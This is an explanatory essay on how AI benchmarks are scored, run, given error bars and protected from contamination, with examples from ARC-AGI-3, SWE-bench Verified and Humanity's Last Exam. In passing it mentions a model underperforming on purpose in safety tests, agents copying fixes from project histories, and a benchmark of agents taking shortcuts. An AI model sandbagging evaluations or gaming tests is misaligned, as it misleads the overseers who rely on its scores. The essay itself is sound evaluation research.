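All three benchmarks use automatic scoring, which limits the questions they can include. FrontierMath requires a model to submit a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number. This makes scoring quick, but a model can get full marks for a correct answer reached through a faulty argument. Mathematicians mostly care about proofs, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* calls checking written proofs "extremely labor intensive".

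That benchmark uses 68 problems written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose a conjecture is about positive integers and its Lean version accidentally includes zero. A model might then disprove the Lean version using zero as a counterexample, and Lean would accept the proof even though the original conjecture remained open. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had an AI system formalise the other 18. Epoch AI's staff reviewed those 18 but say that they are not Lean experts and that errors may exist.

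Tasks with no formal answer need a human marker or a model judge, which is a language model that marks answers. In HLE, the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, only has to find the final answer in a model's response and compare it with the key, so "0.5" and "one half" both count when the key is "1/2". A judge that marks a legal memo or a research plan has far more discretion. Model judges make such tasks cheap enough to include in a benchmark, but they may reward a confident tone or miss a mistake that a specialist would notice.

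Even a small error rate in judging can change the score on a hard benchmark. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly would score 0.98 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, or 23.6%, while one that answers 80% correctly would score 79.4%. Wrongly accepted answers matter most when most answers are wrong, as is true of nearly every hard benchmark at launch.

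Too few studies have measured the errors of real model judges. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), quoted by a commenter in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, found that an unvalidated model judge overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2% on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. The same review found larger errors in ordinary scoring programs. τ-bench, another test of agents, counted some empty responses as successes. On OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, changes to websites had broken the scoring, which underestimated performance on the web-browser tasks by 28%. So a model judge isn't necessarily worse than a scoring program, but designers should compare a sample of its marks with those of experts before they rely on it.

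### The shortage of people who can check

Those experts are hard to find. At five minutes each, the 13,000 questions that passed HLE's filter would take one reviewer about 1,100 hours. Two hours each would be more realistic for questions at this level, and would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Having a second expert check each question would double that. The reviewers would also need to be in the right specialities, some of which have only a handful of active researchers.

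The corrected edition classes 689 questions as uncertain. Zhai and colleagues looked at the questions that had failed their first check. In mathematics and biology, they could decide whether nearly all of the answers were right or wrong, but in physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't do so for two thirds to three quarters of them. Some of these questions need specialist knowledge that the team didn't have, and others depend on conventions that specialists disagree about.

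The shortage also affects coding tasks, even though real projects supply them with tests. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, not to grade every valid solution. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch, which would probably produce fairer tasks but take much more of their time.

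Models helped with every large audit described here, and OpenAI says they can find flaws that were previously too costly to look for at scale. But they also miss some. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a notice from May 2026, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the figure rose to 42% after human review. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers also found more broken tasks than the agents did.

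Reviewing only the questions where models disagree with the answer key can miss errors in the key. If a model makes the same mistake as the question writer, its answer matches the key and the reviewer never sees the question.

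## Running the test and stating how sure the score is

A model's score on a benchmark can vary even when the answer key is perfect. It depends on the harness around the model and on the computing, time and attempts the model is allowed. It also depends partly on luck, because the designers could have picked other tasks and the model could have given other answers.

### Two scores for one model

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover by trying things. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical person needs, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

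The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and when the history gets long it applies "compaction", which replaces old material with a summary. Suppose Astra works out on move 12 that a grey tile rotates the walls. The Standard harness loses this discovery by move 13 unless Astra wrote it down, but the Provider Adapter keeps it, along with any half-finished plan based on it.

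ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost of run) | Provider Adapter harness (cost of run) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
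| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Each headline score is the best in its column, so the two come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness still accounts for nearly all of the gap.

The 62.7% is the better score for comparing models from different companies, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features switched on would learn more from the 99.9%.

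Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that much of the coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Comparisons with people also depend on the harness. In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That result comes from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

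### What a bigger budget buys

Astra's scores in the Standard harness rose with reasoning effort, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. So how much a model gains from extra thinking can depend on whether the harness preserves the results of that thinking.

More effort per move can still lower the total cost. The maximum-effort run in the Standard harness cost about a third less than the low-effort run, perhaps because a model that has understood a game needs fewer moves to finish it. Astra also scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but its policy is to run each test only once, so chance may have played some part.

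The number of attempts is also part of the budget. A company that reports pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, can easily seem far ahead of a rival that reports pass@1.

### Why a weak set-up gives a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which poor elicitation greatly lowered a score. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. OpenAI's staff looked at the attempts and noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each move, and eventually could no longer see its early moves.

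OpenAI then preserved the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of its previous length. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later tested Astra and also found that these two features had a large effect.

The 13.3% was therefore a lower bound on what Sol could do. A fair win shows that a model can win that game, but a loss could be caused by either the model or the set-up. This matters most when a low score would be reassuring. Suppose a model fails 95% of a set of hacking tasks in a harness that deletes its notes. Its developer can't safely conclude that the model would be useless to a criminal, who might well use a better harness. Testing with better tools and more attempts would give stronger evidence, though it wouldn't rule out the possibility that the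 model was underperforming on purpose.

Testers can also help too much. The Decoder reports an experiment with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness presumably supplied much of the strategy, so the 97.1% partly measured their own skill.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed a rule for what help a model may fairly get during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its API users (programmers who connect their own software to the model), provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He admits that models from different companies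 may then run under different conditions.

That is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves readers with more to check. The same article compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score comes from the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Claude's is a leaderboard score, for which ARC Prize uses unpublished games and its own harness. Because the games and harnesses differ, the comparison can't establish which model is better.

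### How much of a score is luck

Once testers have fixed the harness and the budget, they still have only a limited set of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats these as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. The model's true accuracy is its average over that population, and the score is an estimate of it. For tasks marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

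SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of tasks. A model that gets 150 of 200 chemistry questions right has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, in this case from 69% to 81%. If testers drew many fresh sets of 200 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

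Benchmarks that give partial credit, such as ARC-AGI-3, need a formula that uses the observed variance of the task scores instead of p(1 − p). Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models also used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key or for a poor harness, and these can matter far more. Astra's two headline scores were 37 points apart, which is 12 times the standard error in the chemistry example.

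### Small benchmarks need a different interval

The usual confidence interval becomes unreliable when a benchmark is small, especially if the score is near 0% or 100%. FrontierMath's hardest tier has had 43 problems since its correction. If a model solves 42 of them, its score is 97.7% and the usual formula gives an interval from 93% to 102%, even though no score can exceed 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that possible accuracy instead of from the observed score. If the true accuracy were 88%, for example, the standard error would be about 5 points, and 97.7% would be just within range. The interval is roughly 88% to 99.6%. So 42 out of 43 is an excellent result, but a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well about 6%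 of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise Miller's approach on these grounds. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of large samples follow a bell curve. They simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they had set, then counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They also point out that this interval has zero width when a model gets everything right. It would suggest that a perfect score on 20 questions leaves no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval for the same score runs from 84% to 100%.

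They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, calculated by treating every accuracy as equally likely at first and then updating on the results. For 42 out of 43, the Bayesian interval is about 88% to 99.4%, close enough to the Wilson interval that the choice hardly matters here.

The disagreement with Miller is small. Miller relies on the theorem only for large numbers of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands. But they point out that benchmarks with expert-written tasks often have only tens or hundreds, and that nobody can say in advance exactly how many are enough. The better intervals take only a few lines of code, so there is little reason not to use them.

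### Repeated runs and related tasks

Some of the luck comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Testers can reduce this part by asking each question several times and averaging. Miller separates the two sources of variance:

SE² = (V_questions + V_answers/K)/n.

V_questions is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions, V_answers is the average variance of its answers to a single question, and K is the number of answers to each question. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across 200 questions, V_questions is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. The standard error is then 3.5 points with one answer per question and 2.5 points with four. Collecting more answers per question can't bring it below 2.0 points, so testers who want a smaller error need more questions.

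If a tester asks each of these questions ten times, the correct standard error is 2.2 points. Treating the results as 2,000 separate observations would give 1.1. Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much its answers vary, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

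Related questions cause a similar problem. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail in German too, so the ten versions provide much less information than ten different problems would. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly the scores within each group are correlated. With real results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM and 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

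Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates variants of it. When a test had 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from test to test. When a test had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary formula gave confidence intervals of about the same width for both kinds of test, but for the second kind they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

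By a standard approximation, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same group. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. Ten variants per template multiply the variance by 7.7, so 100 problems are as informative as about 13 independent ones. Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, because ρ is typically below 0.04. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects were only as informative as about 26 chosen at random.

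Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups, and a test drawn from a single project can't show how projects differ. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier models' results. This worked well for single-attempt scores, but not when the model had 16 attempts.

How to group the questions also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, every model had a clear rank. With the 57 subjects as the sample instead, the ranks overlapped, and three models could plausibly have been fourth. The second analysis is more relevant to someone who needs a model for a subject that MMLU doesn't cover, but it assumes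 that the 57 subjects are a fair sample of all subjects, although nobody chose them to be one.

### Telling two models apart

If two models take different tests, or if only their overall scores are available, the errors of both add to the uncertainty about the gap. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 79% and another's is 81%. A common standard for planning a test is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power") while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of tasks each model then needs is

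n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²,

where d is the gap and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. For separate tests, V is the sum of the two models' variances, 0.79 × 0.21 + 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.32. With d = 0.02, this comes to about 6,300 tasks.

A paired comparison needs far fewer tasks. Both models attempt the same tasks, and the tester records the difference between their scores on each one. Where both succeed or both fail, the difference is zero, so the difficulty of the task largely cancels out. Suppose the models' results differ on 10% of tasks, with only the better model succeeding on 6% and only the other succeeding on 4%. Then V is 0.10 − 0.02², or just under 0.10, and about 1,950 tasks are enough. On a test of that size, the results would differ on an average of 195 tasks, and the better model would succeed on 117 of them.

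Many benchmarks are much smaller than this. With 500 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, a tester could reliably detect only gaps of about four points or more. Miller works through a similar example with a three-point gap and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is hard to achieve when each question takes an expert a day to write.

Large benchmarks don't always separate closely ranked models either. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the 80% standard to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close for a test of that size, and the number rose to six after adjusting for the grouping of questions by subject. On an older leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs were too close.

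Kotawala's standard requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, while a significance test at the 5% level requires only 1.96, so some of the pairs that fall short of his standard may still differ significantly. One pair of models was 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The gap was significant by one standard test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054), so it would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

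Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half. Miller's planning formula assumes a paired comparison, so the two largely agree on how to plan a test, although Kotawala describes the formula as unpaired.

### Fifty tests at once

Companies often compare models on dozens of benchmarks. Suppose two models are equally good at everything and a tester compares them on 50 benchmarks, each at the 5% significance level. On average, 2.5 of the comparisons will show a "significant" difference that isn't real. If the benchmarks are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one such false difference. Around half of the false differences will favour each model, so either company could probably advertise a benchmark on which its model appears better.

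The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 50 tests has to meet a 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. The paired test that needed 1,950 tasks would now need about 4,250. Holm's version is less strict: it holds the strongest result to 0.05/50, the next to 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

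Leaderboards have the same problem, since ten models make 45 pairs. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction to give each model a range of ranks, which is more informative than a single rank. If three of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, that model ranks between fourth and sixth.

Picking the best of several runs is another form of multiple comparison. If six runs of the same model differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points, the best will be about 2.5 points too high on average. This probably had little effect on Astra's 99.9%, because all six runs with the Provider Adapter scored at least 96.7%, but it could easily determine which model ranks higher when scores are close.

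### What a score report needs

A score is usable only if the reader can tell what produced it and how far to trust it. For the chemistry test, a good report might say that a named version of the model, at high reasoning effort and without tools, answered 200 unrelated questions from version 2 of the benchmark four times each. It would also give the average score of 75%, the standard error of 2.5 points, and the $40 cost of the run, and link to the harness code and settings. To claim that the model beat a rival, the report would also need to give the paired difference with its own standard error, and the number of other comparisons the company had made.

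Published reports often leave out much simpler information. According to TNW, two Stanford researchers found that OpenAI's documentation for Astra didn't give the number of test items in its internal benchmark for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Without that number, nobody can calculate an error bar. *Fortune* also compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise one.

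ARC Prize does better on most of this. It labels the harness, publishes its settings and costs, and releases replays of the games. But it relies on a single run, and its results for Astra have no error bars. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, yet all 12 runs in the Astra table cost more than $17,000. Either the cap no longer applies or ARC Prize counts the cost differently.

The most useful addition to a report would be the result on each task. Readers could then make their own paired comparisons and check for related questions, as Qiu did with public SWE-bench results from 129 systems. If the tasks must stay secret, a company can still publish the results under anonymous task numbers and label the tasks that belong together.

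## Keeping the answers out of training data

Benchmark designers keep tasks secret mainly to prevent contamination, which happens when a model is exposed to the tasks or their answers in training or during the test. Error bars don't reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it on every run.

### Four kinds of contamination

Suppose a maths benchmark asks how many rolls are left if a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and burns 5. The answer is 91. The model's training data may include this exact question and answer, perhaps because someone posted the benchmark on a website. Or it may include a paraphrase, in which a florist packs 12 boxes of 8 tulips and 5 wilt. A model with internet access may also look up the answer during the test, much as some models copied fixes from project histories on SWE-bench Pro.

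In the remaining kind, the developer trains the model on thousands of other word problems with worked solutions. No question has leaked, but the model has learned the format and the usual steps before it is given the question about the baker. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it malpractice, which seems reasonable, since pupils prepare for exams in the same way. But it makes a comparison unfair if only one of the models has had this training.

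The effect of copied tasks is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, it saw 30% of the tasks in training, and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 95%, or 63.5%. In general,

score = (1 − s)a + sr,

where a is the true accuracy, s is the share of tasks the model has seen, and r is its accuracy on those. A model with a true accuracy of 80% and the same exposure would score 84.5%, so it would gain 4.5 points where the weaker model gained 13.5. The weaker model would also beat an uncontaminated rival whose true accuracy was 60%.

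### How to detect it

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in a benchmark. This would catch a copy of the baker question but not the florist version. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts, summarises earlier research showing that text matching misses paraphrased tasks and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark but worded differently.

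Newer checks compare meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, about 5 million pairs in all, to find shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it could miss a training task that contained a test item's answer but had a different question. It also covered only the new training tasks, and a model's earlier training on web pages may already have included the benchmarks.

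Checks for similar meaning also need a cut-off. A word problem about a florist should count as a match for the same problem about a baker, but if every problem with one multiplication and one subtraction counts, almost any arithmetic practice is contamination.

Outsiders usually can't run these checks because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and argued that developers should report them.

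Testers who can't see a model's training data can try to get the model to recite benchmark questions from memory. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Knowing chemistry helps a model find the right answer, but it is little help in guessing which wrong answers the question writer chose, so a model that supplies the missing option has probably seen the question before. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reports that Deng and colleagues found commercial models that could do this. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the question, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to quote it.

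A third approach is to write a second version of the benchmark, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024 Scale AI did this for the school maths benchmark GSM8K, creating GSM1k with about 1,200 questions. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, but the leading models of the time barely dropped. These models are now long out of date, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a leaked benchmark explains most of a good score.

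With 1,200 questions in each version and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a two-point drop on the twin could easily be chance. The new questions might also be slightly harder. And a twin can't detect training on the test task, because practice with word problems raises scores equally on both versions.

Testers can also compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Suppose a model solves 70% of the older tasks and 55% of the newer ones. Some of the drop could be because the newer tasks are harder. To check, testers can run an earlier model whose training ended before any of the tasks appeared. If its score drops from 50% to 45%, increasing difficulty probably explains about 5 of the 15 points, leaving about 10 that could come from contamination. This method relies on an accurate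 cutoff date, but companies often add newer data in later rounds of training.

Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. They believe that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, and they use contamination to dismiss benchmark evidence against that view. They are right that testers can rarely rule contamination out. But the size of the effect matters too, and the GSM1k result suggests that it was small for the best models on that benchmark.

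### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the most closely watched coding benchmark, and it failed partly because of contamination. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to help track how well models could act autonomously, one of the risks covered by its safety policy. Some tasks in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, were nearly impossible, which made models look less capable than they were. One required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the bug report.

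OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score roughly doubled, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the chosen tasks. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with the screening having removed impossible tasks.

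The announcement already warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, since the projects were public. Companies adopted the benchmark anyway, and its scores became standard in launch announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the remaining tasks.

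OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

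The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for a strong model. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If all of these were impossible and the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Some of these tasks were impossible unless a model had already seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. A skilled programmer who didn't know this could have fixed the problem and still failed the tests. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had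 gained in six months, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the solutions and had 15 turns to draw out details, while a second model rated how much the answers revealed. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced a task's description and fix from the task's identifier alone.

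The GPT-5.2 example is less convincing than the Gemini one because the prompt included most of the bug report's title, which said that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess much of the fix from this. Gemini's answer is much harder to explain unless it had seen the task. OpenAI had another model check that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, but it didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite. So the audit shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

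OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because it believed that gains increasingly reflected whether models had seen the tasks in training, rather than better programming. Flawed tests made this worse by rewarding models for remembering details that nobody could work out from the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. That may be so, but OpenAI also found contamination in its own model, and it published task identifiers that let others repeat the check. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch. OpenAI later found that many of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too.

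### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is a marker string (or "canary"), a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find and remove those files from their training data. It works only if developers filter for it, and it doesn't protect a question that someone copies to a forum without the marker. OpenAI recommends combining marker strings with password protection, which stops web crawlers from reading the files.

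Private test sets offer stronger protection. But testing a model over the internet usually sends the questions to the company that runs it, so this protection still depends on the company not training on them. Scores can also reveal answers. If a developer can make unlimited submissions to a multiple-choice test, it can change one answer at a time and see whether the score changes. Three submissions are enough to find the right answer to a question with four options.

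Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. FutureHouse could audit the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they were public. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose a compromise in which designers publish their procedures, keep the questions protected and regularly replace them, under independent oversight. They model a question's usefulness as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

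where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, φ is a function that is highest when the two are equal, and z is the question's exposure from 0 to 1. A question of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.4 has therefore lost 40% of its value for telling models apart.

Esposito and Zhang expect hard questions to leak less, because specialists write them in controlled conditions. SWE-bench Verified is a counterexample, since even its hardest tasks came from public projects. Their proposal would also be expensive, because it needs a steady supply of experts. OpenAI's GDPval is expensive for the same reason, since experts write its tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results.

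Replacing questions regularly also makes scores harder to compare. If a model scores 60% on the January questions and its successor scores 66% on the June questions, the gain may only mean that the June questions were easier. Testers can run both models on the June questions if the older model is still available. Keeping questions secret does not stop scores from rising through ordinary progress. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets saturate about as fast as public ones.

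Unpublished research problems are probably the cleanest source of new tasks. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians, including a Fields Medalist, launched First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished work that no model could have found online. OpenAI worked on them for a week with an unreleased model and claimed that five of its ten solutions were very likely correct. Experts needed days to check the results, and some proofs that had looked credible soon came into doubt. The experts also had to judge whether a proof was original, which can be harder than judging whether it is correct.

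Even if all five solutions had been right, a score of five out of ten would have a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 76%. A set this small can show that a model can do some research mathematics, but it is almost useless for ranking similar models. The problems also work only once, because later models may train on published proofs.

### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, gives a reason to keep using tests whose answers have leaked. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models rather than the scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical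 theory required researchers to restrict access to test sets, but they put them online and competed on them for years, and the field still made progress.

His best evidence comes from image recognition. Models ranked in the same order on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set as on the original. A stricter experiment used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

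The formula for copied tasks shows how a ranking can survive when models have seen some of the answers. If every model has seen the same 30% of a benchmark and gets 95% of those tasks right, a true gap of ten points shrinks to seven, but the order stays the same. In the image experiments, the designs competed after training on the same data. Competing language models are trained on different data, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can easily rank below a weaker one that has. Hardt agrees that this threatens the rankings, and compares the weaker model to a worse student who prepared better for the exam.

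His remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this with 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training compute, the newer models initially scored about 7 points higher on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap fell to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

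Training on 600,000 maths problems might teach a model mathematics, so the extra training could erase a real difference in ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues answer this objection well for multiple-choice tests. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method checks which answer the model rates most likely, without listing the options, and the newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the same options and asked the models to choose one, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so familiarity with multiple choice is the better explanation. The case is weaker for GSM8K, where practice and ability are harder to separate.

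Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

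Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose using the benchmark's own questions as practice material instead. The model first learns from a single question with a known answer. It then answers each of the other questions many times, and the training rewards it for giving its most common answer.

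Before this treatment, versions of a maths model with extra reasoning training scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. Some models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept an advantage, so the treatment doesn't erase every difference.

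Training a model on the test questions could cause the same problem it is meant to solve. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and compared accuracy on the two halves, which was almost the same. But this check can't detect answers that the original model had memorised before the experiment, since they could be in either half.

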